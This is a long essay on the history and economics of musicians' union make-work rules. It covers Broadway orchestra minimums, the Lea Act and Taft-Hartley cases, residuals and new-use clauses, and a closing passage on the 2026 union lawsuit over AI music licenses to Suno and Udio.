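New York's theaters kept a minimum number of musicians long after radio gave up its quotas. Local 802's 1963 contract tied the size of the orchestra to the number of seats, according to Allegro's *The History of Broadway Theatre Minimums* (2002). A theater with 1,000 to 1,100 seats needed 16 players and a larger one needed 25, while the union's board set the number for smaller theaters. By 1972 the contract listed a number for each theater. Theaters that usually staged plays probably got lower numbers than they would have based on size alone.

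| Theater | 1963 rule, by seats | 1972 | 1993 | 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broadway | 25 | 26 | 26 | 19 |
| Majestic | 25 | 26 | 26 | 18 |
| St. James | 25 | 26 | 24 | 19 |
| Neil Simon | 25 | 20 | 20 | 14 |
| Broadhurst | 25 | 16 | 15 | 12 |
| Ethel Barrymore | 16 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Nederlander | 25 | 16 | 5 | 4 |
| Ambassador | 16 | 9 | 3 | 3 |

The 2011 figures come from the contract between AFM Local 802 and the Broadway League, which represents producers and theater owners (2011). The numbers include the conductor. A revival could use the number of players in the original Broadway orchestration if that was lower, and concerts had no minimum. A producer that hired more players than the minimum could dismiss the extra ones after ten weeks if it had warned them when it hired them.

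A producer who wanted a smaller orchestra could also apply for a "Special Situation." A committee of two members from each side and one or three neutral members decided the request, mainly on artistic grounds. For example, the composer might have intended a small band, or the show might belong to a musical genre that did not call for a traditional pit orchestra. The contract listed *Rent*, *Chicago* and *Mamma Mia!* among the shows that qualified. The committee was supposed to rule within 48 hours of hearing both sides, and either side could take the result to arbitration.

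The minimums also became the union's main protection against electronic instruments. Until 1987, producers needed the union's permission to use a synthesizer, and the union was supposed to grant it only if no musician lost work or income. That year, the union agreed to let producers use any recorded or electronic music as long as they hired the minimum number of players. In return, the League agreed not to bargain over the minimums until September 1993.

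### The virtual orchestra and the 2003 strike

By 2003 producers had a better machine, the virtual orchestra, a computer system that imitated a pit orchestra with synthesized and sampled sounds. The Christian Science Monitor's *A Broadway showstopper* reported that some touring shows already used one. Amplification had made the substitution easier. Lon Hoyt, who conducted *Hairspray*, told the paper that electronics compressed the band's sound so that audiences could hear the singers, which made the live music sound smaller.

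The League said that it would use virtual orchestras only if the musicians went on strike. The union did not believe this, as its counsel Leonard Leibowitz wrote in Allegro's *Broadway Epilogue* (2003), and it did not want audiences to hear a virtual orchestra at all. Many theatergoers were tourists from cities where the music at "Broadway shows" was mostly mechanical, and they might not have objected. Local 802 had asked moviegoers to boycott recorded music in 1936, but this time it avoided leaving the choice to the audience.

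The producers' improved final offer would have cut the highest minimum to 15 musicians. The musicians struck after the last show on March 6. Actors and stagehands refused to cross their picket lines, and every musical closed except *Cabaret*, whose musicians had a separate contract. AFM Local 802's *Broadway Musicians Take a Stand* acknowledges that without the actors and stagehands, producers could have tried to run the shows with virtual orchestras. The musicians of 1928 lacked this kind of support. Movie theaters could operate without an orchestra as long as the projectionists worked, but a musical could not run without its cast, even with a very good virtual orchestra.

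After four days Mayor Michael Bloomberg brought in a mediator, and the two sides settled overnight. The Southeast Missourian's *Broadway musicians end strike, cut number of players* reported that the minimum in the 13 largest theaters, which had been 24 to 26 musicians in the very biggest, fell to 18 or 19 and would stay there for ten years. At the Majestic, the union kept three of the eleven jobs in dispute, which left the minimum closer to the producers' offer than to the old rule.

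Broadway kept its orchestras after the minimums were lowered, although a trumpeter had said in the Los Angeles Times' *Broadway Strike Turns Into Musical Showstopper* that lowering them would mean saying "goodbye to the orchestras." Shows that had opened by the end of May kept the old minimums, and *Wicked* opened that autumn with 24 players, more than the contract then required of any new show.

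The settlement also ended two practices that had made the rule look foolish. An arbitrator had let the producers of *Saturday Night Fever* count actors and singers with toy instruments toward the minimum, and other producers had met it by paying "walkers" who did not play. After 2003, a producer who was refused a smaller orchestra had to fill the minimum with musicians who played. The union was right to insist on this, since audiences could at least hear the musicians whom producers had to hire.

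### The economics of make-work rules

These rules probably have little direct effect on Broadway ticket prices, although the usual objection to them is that customers pay for labor that nobody needs. In the last year of the 2011 contract, a musician cost at least $1,775.75 a week, including the instrument allowance but not benefits. A producer who had to hire eight unwanted players at that rate would have paid about $14,200 a week, or $1.61 a ticket if all eight performances sold out in a theater with 1,100 seats.

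The producer might not be able to pass on even that much. The orchestra costs the same whether the theater is full or half empty, so a producer already charging the most profitable price has no reason to raise it. Successful shows earn less. Shows that barely cover their costs suffer more, because an extra $14,200 a week could close them early or keep them from opening. Audiences then have fewer shows to choose from, and actors and stagehands lose work along with the musicians.

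Both sides on Broadway evidently took this possibility seriously. In 1993 they reduced the minimum to five or fewer musicians in many of the older, less popular theaters, hoping to attract less traditional musicals that producers might otherwise take elsewhere. The Nederlander's minimum fell from 16 to five after the League pointed out that no musical had played there since about 1980, which meant the old minimum was not creating any jobs there.

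Employers can also switch to something the rule does not cover, such as a concert, a play or a show written for a small band. In 1938 the Los Angeles Local stopped film studios from reusing old recordings in new pictures. The studios responded partly by hiring smaller orchestras, which hurt some of the players the rule was meant to help.

Leibowitz defended the 2003 settlement by saying that the number of Broadway jobs had risen substantially after the cuts of 1975 and 1993. He gave no figures. If jobs did rise, Broadway may have been growing anyway, or the cuts may have helped by making more musicals worth producing, which would weaken a union's case for high minimums. The effect of the cuts is even harder to judge because some long-running shows kept their old orchestras.

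The best argument for the rules is that they slow job losses and give people time to adjust. Theater contracts kept Washington's musicians on the payroll for almost three years after sound film arrived, and Broadway's minimums have lasted much longer. In 2003, New York's Local 802 was the only AFM local that still had theater minimums. Machines spread in touring shows, and the same might have happened in New York without the minimums, although touring companies also had to pay to move and house their players.

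The union can also trade a minimum for higher pay. Suppose a producer wants 18 players and the contract requires 26. Removing the requirement would save about $14,200 a week at the 2015 scale. If the union got all of that for the 18 remaining players, each would receive an extra $789 a week. In practice the union would get less, but current members could still gain a good deal by giving up jobs that other musicians might have held later. The trade is even more attractive to the people voting on it when it protects the orchestras of running shows, as the 2003 settlement did.

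Suttmann (2025) writes in *Solidarity Forever!* that the League had told musicians for years to "buy" their raises with cuts elsewhere in the contract, and that the musicians had given up many work rules to win the last comparable gain for the health fund. Each such trade leaves the union with less to offer in the next negotiation.

In the most recent rounds of bargaining, the musicians refused to trade away their hiring minimums. Cutler (2024), in *A Deep Dive into the New Broadway Agreement*, reported a 4.5 percent raise without concessions but warned that the League might target the minimums next. A year later the League proposed new terms for transferring shows that could have affected the minimums. It withdrew those proposals in mid-October 2025, shortly after 98 percent of voting musicians authorized a strike, according to AFM Local 802's *Broadway Bargaining Updates* (2025). Haines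 (2025), in *The Show Almost Didn't Go On*, recounts that both sides dropped everything except wages and health contributions on the last day of talks.

Playbill's *Broadway Musicians Approve New Contract; Strike Officially Averted* (2025) reported that the union did not publish the new contract's terms. Some numbers may have changed in the contracts between 2016 and 2024. But the final bargaining in 2025 left work rules alone, so the minimums in force at that time should continue until the contract expires on August 27, 2028.

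## How Congress and the courts answered the musicians

Congress aimed the Lea Act of 1946 at the AFM's conduct in broadcasting. For 34 years, a union leader who called a strike to make a radio station hire a minimum number of musicians risked a year in prison under the act, although Broadway's musicians can legally strike for such a minimum. The Taft-Hartley Act of 1947 applied to unions in most industries, but its limits on featherbedding were much milder, and the Supreme Court later read them narrowly.

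### The summer camp at Interlochen

The National Music Camp at Interlochen, Michigan, chose its pupils by national competition, and NBC had broadcast their summer concerts since 1930. A sponsor paid for a standby orchestra of union musicians in the first year, but after that the concerts had no sponsor and nobody paid standbys. Petrillo told NBC to drop the series in 1941, but he let that summer's concerts go ahead on the understanding that NBC would consult him before planning the next ones. Leiter writes that NBC planned them without doing so, and in July 1942 Petrillo ordered it to cancel them.

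The union's argument was reasonable in theory. Its contract with NBC allowed only professional musicians on the air, the camp charged $300 for eight weeks, and the camp's instructors formed the core of the orchestra. The union also argued that an hour of airtime for amateurs meant an hour less for professionals, but NBC filled the gap with a studio orchestra and hired nobody. Stations did not always use all the hours they paid their staff musicians for, so more playing time did not necessarily mean higher wages.

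In late 1941 Petrillo had kept school bands in Chicago, Cleveland and several other cities off the air, and few people had noticed. Interlochen had a better advocate in its founder, Joseph Maddy, a music professor at the University of Michigan who had belonged to the AFM since 1909. He took his complaint to the press and to Congress. The Federal Communications Commission, which licenses radio stations, began an investigation at the urging of Senator Arthur Vandenberg of Michigan.

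Petrillo had also just announced the recording ban, and the press attacked him for both. According to NAB, Elmer Davis of the Office of War Information asked Petrillo to call off the ban and quoted Petrillo's own promise to Roosevelt of "Music For Morale." Broadcasting (1943) quoted a newspaper that called Petrillo a "labor dictator" venting his anger on an industry that had done nothing to him. The Gallup poll in which 73 percent of respondents wanted legal action against Petrillo came after both disputes had begun, so it can't show which dispute bothered people more.

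The Interlochen story disappeared from the newspapers in 1943, but Petrillo revived it early in 1944 when he boasted to his members that there had been no school orchestras on the networks the year before, "and there never will be" without the union's permission. Maddy sent the statement to a Senate committee. Vandenberg then introduced a bill, which contained no penalties, to protect noncommercial educational broadcasts. The Senate passed it in December 1944, but the House ran out of time, and the Senate passed it again early in 1945. Petrillo responded by putting the camp on the union's unfair list, so no member could teach or conduct there.

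### From a school-band bill to the Lea Act

Members of the House wanted a tougher law, mainly because of how the union was imposing hiring quotas on radio stations. Since 1940 Petrillo had told individual stations how many musicians to hire. If a network affiliate refused, he first withdrew the famous bands that the network broadcast from hotels and clubs, then withdrew its studio musicians, and finally threatened to strike its sponsored programs. Leiter reports that whenever the union made a serious effort against a network station, it won.

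The most damaging of these victories was at KSTP in St. Paul, where musicians struck in 1944 despite organized labor's wartime no-strike pledge. The union ignored orders from the National War Labor Board, and Petrillo evaded arrest after a Minneapolis court ordered it. KSTP gave in after 11 months, and the union gained a few jobs there. In Leiter's judgment, the strike also made many members of Congress bitterly resentful of the union.

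The House committee's report, which NAB published, warned of a "rising tide of unconscionable demands" against which broadcasters were powerless. That was close to the truth for network affiliates, but stations without a network could play records and ignore a strike. Petrillo refused to attend the committee's hearings. According to NAB, the House first passed the bill on February 21, 1946, and approved the final version 186 to 16 on March 29. Fewer than half of the House's members voted, but the union plainly had little support there. President Truman signed the Act on April 16.

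The U.S. Congress (1946) made it a crime to use force, threats or "other means" to compel a station to:

- employ more people than it needed "to perform actual services," or pay money instead of employing them;
- pay for work that nobody would do, or pay more than once for the same work;
- keep foreign programs off the air, or educational and cultural programs that made no money for the performers or the station.

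The Act also prohibited using coercion to obtain payments for making or using recordings intended for broadcasting, or to restrict their use. A union could not demand another payment when a station repeated a program from a recording. The AFM had demanded double pay when a network wanted to use a recording to repeat Jack Benny's show for the Pacific coast. Offenders faced up to a year in prison, a $1,000 fine or both.

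Under the Act, a station could still hire as many musicians as it liked, and a union could still ask it to hire them. People could also enforce their contract rights by lawful means. Bing Crosby, Bob Hope and Frank Sinatra opposed the Act as too severe. The radio performers' union also appeared to be at risk, because it used many of the same practices.

The provisions on recordings might have threatened the royalty that record companies had begun to pay in 1943. Leiter thinks they did not, though he notes that nobody had tested the question by 1953. The union could have argued that companies made records for the home, since radio stations bought very few. It would have had a much weaker argument for transcriptions, which companies made specifically for broadcasting.

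### The test case at WAAF

Petrillo declared the Act unconstitutional and set out to break it. He chose WAAF in Chicago, which Television Digest and FM Reports (1946) described as a relatively obscure daytime station with no network. He said he chose it because it made $200,000 in profits.

Judge Walter La Buy recounted in *United States v. Petrillo* (1948) that records and transcriptions filled 90 percent of WAAF's musical programming. The station employed three union members as record librarians, and in May 1946 Petrillo demanded that it hire three more people as staff musicians. The station's lawyer told him it would probably accept one. Petrillo refused, called the three librarians out on strike and posted a picket. Leiter reports that the switchboard operator and another woman in the office took over the librarians' work. The station's managers later testified that the dispute had not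 inconvenienced them. The strike was useless against WAAF, but that did not matter much because Petrillo wanted a prosecution.

La Buy ruled in December 1946 that the Act was unconstitutional because it restricted peaceful picketing, was too vague, unfairly singled out radio workers and treated a refusal to work as coercion. Petrillo thanked God for the federal courts. Clarence Lea, the California congressman who sponsored the Act, called the ruling "a challenge to the incoming Congress which I hope it will accept," as Heinl Radio Business Letter (1946) reported.

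The U.S. Supreme Court reversed La Buy by five votes to three on June 23, 1947. Justice Hugo Black wrote that a jury could decide how many employees a station needed, just as juries decide other difficult questions of fact, and need not accept the employer's word. He also held that Congress could outlaw a practice in one industry and allow it in others. The Court did not decide whether the government could punish Petrillo for picketing or for calling a strike, because those questions depended on how the government applied the Act.

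Justice Stanley Reed argued in dissent that nobody could know how many workers a broadcaster "needed" without first deciding how good its programs should be. He also asked whether a jury should consider the skill of the workers, the quality of the management, or the benefits of shorter hours. This was a serious problem for a law about musicians in particular, because a station can broadcast records all day without any musicians. How many it needs depends entirely on whether it should offer live music.

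When the case went back to La Buy, an economist argued for that obligation in his testimony. The Federal Communications Commission had said stations had a duty to offer local talent, and had found that the average station employed less than a third of one full-time musician. The economist concluded that WAAF needed three more musicians. La Buy disagreed because the station relied heavily on records, but early in 1948 he acquitted Petrillo anyway. The prosecution had to prove that Petrillo knew the extra musicians were unnecessary, and nobody had told him. The station had complained only that his demand was unfair because a larger competitor employed fewer people.

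Petrillo had told reporters that he was breaking the law on purpose, but La Buy ruled that Petrillo's opinion of his own conduct could not make him guilty. La Buy also found that Petrillo wanted the new musicians to perform and had not threatened anyone with force. The librarians' contracts incorporated the union's rules, which allowed its president to withdraw members from a job, and the Act protected such rights.

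Another employer could easily have supplied the missing proof by telling the union in writing that it did not need more musicians. It would have been harder to show that a union demanding live performances was not seeking real work.

### What the Lea Act changed

The union stopped collecting standby fees from radio despite the acquittal, and the number of staff musicians fell substantially in the following years. International Musician (1980) blames the Act for the eventual decline of live music on radio. That probably overstates the Act's effect, because most stations already employed few or no musicians when Congress passed it. But the risk of prosecution must have made it harder for the union to resist the decline.

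The Act did very little for Interlochen. In September 1947 the union agreed with music educators on which engagements belonged to schools and which to professionals, and it let school orchestras back on the air. But it kept the camp on its unfair list, and the networks still would not broadcast the camp's concerts. The union had expelled Maddy early in 1946. It seems to have had an unwritten understanding with the networks that they would generally not carry foreign music. Since the Act punished only coercion, it could not help much when a network preferred to avoid a quarrel with the union.

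Ned Guthrie, a union member, led a seven-year campaign to repeal the Lea Act. The House approved repeal by voice vote, and *Public Law 96-507* removed the Act's provisions on December 8, 1980. By the union's own account, musicians had lost nearly all their radio work within a few years of the Lea Act's passage, so repeal restored their bargaining rights when few jobs were left.

### Taft-Hartley and the money

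Section 302 of the Taft-Hartley Act generally prohibited employers from paying money to union representatives. It exempted jointly controlled employee welfare funds, but the AFM's royalty fund did not qualify. An exempt fund also needed a written agreement stating its purpose and an impartial umpire to settle disagreements between the two sides.

The law did not prohibit the royalty itself. A jointly run fund could have qualified under the exception, because employers could have stopped union leaders from spending the money as they pleased. Leiter thinks such a fund could have helped musicians in general, not only the companies' own employees, since the Supreme Court had interpreted "employee" broadly in another case. If he is right, Petrillo objected mainly to sharing control.

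The independent trust that the two sides chose instead apparently did not have to meet the conditions, because it paid for public concerts and the union did not receive the money. The AFM used a joint board for its pension fund. In 1980 that board had six employer trustees and six union trustees, according to International Musician.

### Taft-Hartley and unwanted work

The House also wanted to extend the Lea Act's ban on unneeded workers to other industries. Its version of the Taft-Hartley bill, passed in April 1947, prohibited strikes to make an employer hire more people than it "reasonably required." Senator Robert Taft and the Senate's other negotiators refused. Taft thought it unworkable to let a board or court decide "that so many men are all right, and so many men are too many" in hundreds of industries. He also wanted to wait for the Supreme Court's decision on the Lea Act, which came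 the same day the Senate voted to override Truman's veto and Taft-Hartley became law.

Congress settled for section 8(b)(6), which made it an unfair labor practice for a union to force an employer to pay for services "which are not performed or not to be performed." The National Labor Relations Board could order the union to stop, but the violation was not a crime. As an example, Taft said a musicians' union could not demand ten players when there was room for only six and then insist on pay for the other four.

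On March 9, 1953, the Supreme Court decided two cases about the provision. The first concerned newspaper advertisements. An advertiser could send newspapers a cardboard mold of an ad that printers elsewhere had already set in type. Each newspaper could print from a metal cast of the mold without having its own printers set the ad. The printers' union had persuaded publishers to let its members set a duplicate anyway, during slack periods. Newspapers usually melted down this "bogus" type without using it.

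Justice Harold Burton (1953), in *American Newspaper Publishers Association v. National Labor Relations Board*, upheld "setting bogus," in which printers set type for advertisements that had already been set elsewhere, though he called it wasteful. He reasoned that the printers had actually done the work, so the payment was not for services "not performed," even though the publisher had no use for the result. Setting bogus usually took 2 to 5 percent of printers' time. It cost the Rochester Democrat & Chronicle more than $5,000 a year and the New York Times about $150,000. Publishers who set the original advertisements benefited from the rule because it raised their competitors' costs.

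The other case came from the Palace Theater in Akron, Ohio. From 1940 to 1947, whenever a traveling band performed, the theater paid its former pit musicians the minimum union wage for doing nothing. After Taft-Hartley passed, the Akron Local stopped asking for this money and instead asked the theater to hire an orchestra to play overtures, intermission music and "chasers" while the audience left. The theater refused, and the union would not consent to traveling bands appearing there.

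Burton (1953), in *National Labor Relations Board v. Gamble Enterprises, Inc*, ruled for the union again because the union was offering real performances by competent musicians. He said a token performance would not be enough and the theater was free to decline the offer, as it had done repeatedly. The theater had lost at least two traveling bands because of the union's pressure, but the case records no lasting agreement to employ local players. The ruling protected the Local's right to make the demand, which was worth much less than the pay it had received before 1947.

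Both decisions were six to three. Chief Justice Fred Vinson, who in 1944 had failed to talk Petrillo out of the recording ban, dissented in both, as did Justice Tom Clark. Clark complained that "the more wasteful the practice the less effectual the statute is." He was right about bogus type. A publisher would have been better off paying printers to rest than paying them to use its machines and metal needlessly, but the law prohibited only the payment for rest.

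The remaining dissenter was different in each case. Justice William Douglas would have banned bogus type but allowed the Akron orchestra, because audiences would at least hear it. Justice Robert Jackson would have done the reverse, because he saw bogus as an old custom that wages and other terms had long since adjusted to, and the orchestra as a new trick to evade the law. Douglas's distinction fits the wording of section 8(b)(6) better, and nothing in the section exempts old customs. But Jackson's argument makes some economic sense, since printers may have accepted lower wages in return for the extra work.

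The provision therefore covered little beyond pay for doing nothing, and a union could usually avoid violating it by offering some work. To prohibit more, Congress would have had to let officials decide how many workers each business needed. It had tried that in one industry, and the only prosecution brought by 1953 had ended in an acquittal.

| Union practice | Lea Act (radio only) | Taft-Hartley Act |
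|---|---|---|
| Pay for standbys who do no work | Crime to compel it | Unfair labor practice |
| Minimum number of players who perform | Crime to compel a station to hire people the union knew it did not need | Legal |
| Royalty fund controlled by the union alone | Apparently unaffected | Illegal |
| Royalty fund run jointly or by an independent trustee | Apparently unaffected | Legal if it met the conditions or fell outside them |
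| Refusal to make recordings | Uncertain for recordings meant for broadcasting | A labor board official rejected a complaint against the 1948 ban |

### How much was Petrillo's fault

Leiter blames Petrillo for much of the trouble. He points out that Weber had just as much power and won substantial gains without attracting such hostility. The comparison is a little generous to Weber, whose radio quotas lapsed after the Justice Department advised that they were illegal, but Congress did not pass a law against him.

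The Lea Act was plainly a response to the AFM, since its provisions closely matched Petrillo's disputes over standbys, school orchestras, foreign programs and repeated broadcasts. Leiter thinks make-work was a more serious problem on the railroads and in the building trades, yet Congress acted first against musicians. According to NAB, Senator Burton Wheeler had warned Petrillo at the 1943 hearing that many people thought he was doing "a great disservice to the labor movement."

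Truman did not defend the musicians' union against the Lea Act, though he was willing to defend other unions. In June 1946, two months after signing the act, he vetoed the Case bill, which would have restricted unions generally, and a year later he vetoed Taft-Hartley.

Wider hostility to unions explains Taft-Hartley much better than anger at the musicians does. Congress had already restricted strikes in 1943, over Roosevelt's veto, after a series of coal stoppages. A huge wave of strikes followed the war, and in November 1946 the Republicans won both houses of Congress. The musicians did influence the details of the new law. Taft and Senator Joseph Ball of Minnesota, where KSTP's musicians had struck, both used the example of a standby orchestra to explain section 8(b)(6). But the coal miners' welfare fund had alarmed people far more than the musicians' free concerts had, and Congress would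 probably have regulated union funds even without Petrillo.

A more tactful leader would therefore probably still have lost sole control of the royalty. If Congress had still included section 8(b)(6) in Taft-Hartley, he would also have had to give up radio standbys when that law took effect in August 1947, so the Lea Act ended them at most 16 months early. The Lea Act did more lasting harm by exposing the union to prosecution whenever it struck to make a radio station hire musicians who would actually play.

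## Payment for each later use: copyright, residuals and new-use clauses

A trust fund spreads the money from recordings across a whole profession, but many performers preferred to be paid directly each time somebody reused their work. Direct payment also avoided some legal trouble, because Taft-Hartley's limits on union-run funds do not apply to wages that an employer owes its own workers. In the 1930s, bandleaders tried to get such payments without a union contract by claiming to own their recorded performances.

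### The bandleaders' property claim

Fred Waring led a popular dance orchestra of about 25 players. In 1935 he and a Philadelphia lawyer, Maurice Speiser, founded the National Association of Performing Artists with Bing Crosby and other stars, according to Mostly IP History's *Fred Waring and the Pennsylvanian Litigation* (2018). Members sued in three states at once, with Waring filing in Pennsylvania, Paul Whiteman in New York, and Wayne King and Jan Garber in California.

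Waring had a lot to lose from stations playing his records. The Ford Motor Company paid his orchestra $13,500 for each weekly broadcast, while the Victor company had paid it $250 for each of the two recordings in dispute. Station WDAS in Philadelphia bought one of these records, which sold for 75 cents, and played it on the air. With enough of Waring's records, a station could offer something close to Ford's program for a few dollars.

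The station had bought a license from the composers' society because the Copyright Act gave composers control over public performances of their songs, but the Act gave performers nothing. Waring had expected stations to play his records, so he had arranged for Victor to print "Not licensed for radio broadcast" on the labels.

In *Waring v. WDAS Broadcasting Station, Inc.* (1937), the Supreme Court of Pennsylvania upheld an order barring the station from playing the records. The court reasoned that a composition on paper is incomplete until someone performs it, so a performer who adds something of real artistic value owns a share of the result. Selling the record did not surrender that right, because the record's label reserved it. The court found this restriction reasonable because broadcasting a record was very different from playing it at home, and violations were easy to detect. It also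 held that the broadcast was unfair competition.

The ruling favored stars because it covered only artists who raised their interpretations "to the realm of independent works of art." The court treated Ford's fee as evidence that Waring's band had done so. The right belonged to the incorporated orchestra, in which Waring held 98 of the 100 shares, so none of his players could claim part of it individually. An unemployed theater violinist could have gained only if the higher cost of broadcasting records had led stations to hire more live bands.

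Broadcasters had begun to resist well before the appeal. Broadcasting (1936) reported that after Waring won at trial in January 1936, the broadcasters' trade association told stations that the ruling had no effect outside Pennsylvania. North Carolina's legislature went further in 1939 and abolished such rights in records sold in the state.

### How the claim ended

Whiteman's suit reached the federal appeals court in New York in 1940. He wanted to stop his records from being broadcast by WNEW, the station that later played smuggled British records during the recording ban. RCA, which had made most of Whiteman's records, claimed that it owned any right to control their broadcast. Some of the records had the same warning on their labels as Waring's, and later labels allowed only noncommercial use at home.

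Judge Learned Hand ruled against both Whiteman and RCA in *RCA v. Whiteman*. He assumed for the sake of argument that Whiteman had once owned a right in his performance, but held that any such right ended when RCA sold the record. Copyright would at most have let Whiteman or RCA stop others from copying the performance, but WNEW had only played a disc it owned. A notice on the label could not take away a buyer's freedom to play the disc. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

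The Pennsylvania ruling still applied in that state, but most of the record and network business was in New York. A musician there now had no control over a record once somebody bought it, so he could only demand payment before making it. A bandleader who refused to record on his own would lose the work to a competitor. A refusal could work only if nearly all musicians joined it, and only the AFM could organize that.

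The decision removed the union's main alternative to a recording ban. If RCA had won, record companies could have charged stations for each broadcast, and the union might have bargained for a share instead of trying to stop recording, though it would still have needed some way to make the companies share the money. The idea of a ban predated the decision, since the Chicago ban had begun in February 1937, before either appeals court ruled.

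### Actors, writers and old films

Waring and Whiteman had failed to win payment for reuse by claiming property rights, but actors and writers won it by contract. By the early 1950s their unions had secured payments, called residuals, when television stations repeated filmed programs. These payments originally stopped after a certain number of reruns.

Payment for films made for theaters was harder to win. Studios sold their films from before August 1948 to television and paid the actors nothing. MCA, for example, paid $50 million in 1958 for Paramount's older films. The actors' contract had left payment for later films unsettled, but it allowed their union to cancel it if a studio sold those films without a deal on payment. Studios therefore had good reason to hold back their newer films, which grew more valuable as television spread.

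The Writers Guild struck in January 1960, and the Screen Actors Guild, led by Ronald Reagan, followed on March 7. The studios objected to paying people twice for one job. Universal, which Decca then controlled, settled with the actors before their strike began, much as Decca had broken with the other record companies in 1943. The other major studios held out for six weeks against the actors and about five months against the writers.

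The actors' and writers' unions both won residuals on theatrical films made from 1960 on, and both gave up payment for earlier ones. Suppose a studio licensed a 1961 film to television for $200,000. The contract let it deduct 40 percent for distribution, which left $120,000. The actors received 6 percent of that, or $7,200. They divided it according to their pay and the time they had worked, so an actor entitled to a tenth would get $720. The writers received 1.2 percent of the full fee, or $2,400. The cast would be paid again only if the studio licensed the film again, and a second license for $100,000 would bring them another $3,600.

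The studios paid about $2.25 million to start the actors' pension and health plans, and in exchange the actors gave up residuals on films made between 1948 and 1960. At the new rate, which came to 3.6 percent of the license fee, actors would have earned that much from $62.5 million in television sales. One studio's older films had just sold for $50 million, so the actors probably gave up far more than they received.

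Actors who had done their best work before 1960 lost the most. Mickey Rooney sued the studios over his early films, but a federal court ruled in 1982 that his contracts had given them the right to show the films in media that did not yet exist. Younger actors who had made few films before 1960 gained a great deal, because they would receive a pension as well as residuals on their future work. The settlement therefore had a good chance of passing a membership vote, even though it was unfair to some of the stars whose films had made the issue worth fighting over.

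Film musicians were paid for films sold to television before the actors were, but in 1955 Petrillo diverted the money to the trust fund. In the early 1970s the musicians won a new fund that collected about 1 percent of a film's later revenue and paid it to those who had played on that film.

### Whether a rerun takes away work

The unions argued that a rerun competes with new work. A network that repeats a program does not need to hire a cast, a writer or an orchestra to make a new one for that hour. The AFM had made a similar argument about records. The competition can be especially direct for a familiar actor, since producers may not want to hire someone whose old programs are already on many channels.

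The studios reasonably answered that actors had agreed to a wage for the whole job and that reruns kept them famous. Residuals are partly a delayed wage, because a producer who must pay actors more if a program succeeds will try to pay them less at the start, and some actors will accept this. The annual total of residuals therefore overstates what the unions won.

Residuals compensated actors for lost work but did little to prevent it. If a new half-hour episode costs $50,000 and a rerun costs $10,000, paying the cast $2,000 for the rerun still leaves it $38,000 cheaper. In the 1950s a series commonly had 39 new episodes a year; by the late 1970s it had about two dozen. In 1972 a film editor, Bernard Balmuth, asked the Federal Communications Commission to limit evening reruns, and the Commission eventually refused.

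### The shares set by Congress

Congress gave sound recordings federal copyright in 1972, but only against copying, so broadcasters could still play records without paying the performers. It changed this for digital services in 1995. Satellite radio and internet stations that choose the songs for their listeners must pay for the recordings, and the law divides the money:

| Recipient | Share | From $1 million in royalties |
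|---|---|---|
| Owner of the recording, usually a record company | 50% | $500,000 |
| Featured artists | 45% | $450,000 |
| Session musicians | 2.5% | $25,000 |
| Backing singers | 2.5% | $25,000 |

An earlier law, passed in 1992, had put a royalty on digital recorders and blank digital media. Session musicians received 2.625 percent of the portion set aside for sound recordings, but the recorders sold poorly, so the musicians earned little from the royalty.

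The session players' share is small, but they did not have to strike for it and a record company cannot bargain it away. The law also covers nonunion players. It does not cover services such as Spotify that let listeners choose a particular song. Record companies license those services directly, so the players' share depends on their contracts.

At the start of 2026, AM and FM radio stations, which had done so much damage to live musicians, still owed performers nothing for airplay, though they paid songwriters and music publishers. The American Music Fairness Act, reintroduced in Congress in 2025, would require stations to pay performers too, but would cap the fee for small stations at $500 a year. Broadcasters oppose the bill, partly on the old argument that airplay is free advertising. That argument is more convincing for a featured singer, who can sell concert tickets, than for an anonymous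 session violinist.

### How a new-use clause works

Session musicians depend mostly on union contracts for reuse pay, because under Article 26 of the AFM's recording contract the record company owns the copyright in everything they play. The company may use the music in any medium, including those "hereafter invented." Article 21 requires the company to pay the musicians if it uses a recording for a purpose the contract does not cover. If a recording is used in a film, for example, each player generally receives what the union's film contract would have paid for recording the same music.

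The American Federation of Musicians' 2017 contract set special rates for several kinds of use. When a company licensed a recording to a video game for a flat fee of at least $30,000, each session player received $198 plus a pension contribution of 14.17 percent. Ten players would have cost the company about $2,260, or 7.5 percent of a $30,000 fee. The cost would have been the same with a $300,000 fee, but less than 1 percent of the total.

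If the fee was below $30,000, the players received no individual payment. The company instead paid 3 percent of the fee, two-thirds to the pension fund and one-third to the trust fund for free concerts. Many other small licenses worked similarly, but two-thirds of the money went to the Special Payments Fund, the pool for recording musicians. According to the contract, pooling saves the fund from having to identify who played on each recording.

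Reuse pay can be a serious burden because it requires accurate records that may be decades old. AFM Local 47 in Los Angeles advises musicians to make sure someone files a report of each session, so that they can collect if a film or commercial later uses the music. Players in a large orchestra may also receive very little each. Under a film agreement published by AFM Local 47, a producer who reused a clip of soundtrack in certain circumstances owed $1,000 for the first minute and $500 for each additional 30 seconds. A two-minute clip would cost $2,000, or $40 for each player in an orchestra of 50.

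### The Suno and Udio licenses

In June 2024 the major record companies sued Suno and Udio, two companies whose AI models generate music from a written description. The record companies accused both of copying recordings without permission to train the models. Universal settled with Udio in October 2025. Warner settled with Udio in November and with Suno a few days later. The settlements included licenses to use the record companies' recordings.

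The American Federation of Musicians sued Universal and Warner on June 5, 2026, for failing to pay its members or tell the union which recordings they had licensed. Warner replied that the union had sued Warner's parent company, which had not signed the contract, so the union named Warner Records and Atlantic instead. The union's *First Amended Complaint and Jury Trial Demand* (2026), filed on July 24, estimates that the licenses cover thousands of recordings made under union contracts. The union wants damages and a declaration that the companies broke Article 21.

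The union's complaint makes good use of the companies' earlier lawsuits, in which they told the courts that AI music threatened to flood the market and reduce the royalties paid to artists. The companies were now licensing recordings to the same AI firms. This is embarrassing for them, but it has little to do with the meaning of Article 21. A company can object to unlicensed copying and later sell a license without contradicting itself.

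Featured artists may do better than session players under these deals. Complete Music Update's *US musicians' union sues Universal and Warner over AI deals* (2026) reports that the companies planned to ask artists before allowing their voices to be cloned, but to include whole catalogs in Udio's training data without asking. According to the article, session musicians would probably receive nothing.

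### Two readings of Article 21

The dispute is mainly about one sentence, which requires a company that puts a recording to a new use to pay the musicians what they would get for that use under "the AFM agreement that would then be effective." No AFM agreement sets a rate for training AI, as the union's lawyer has conceded.

The companies say they owe nothing. Universal called the clause "a rate-conversion provision" in a letter to the court, according to Music Business Worldwide's *US musicians' union files amended lawsuit against Universal and Warner*. Warner Music Group (2026) argued that Article 21 "merely points to other agreements," and that the union wanted a judge to grant it terms it had not yet won in its current contract talks. Warner noted that the parties signed the contract in March 2023, before Suno and Udio existed.

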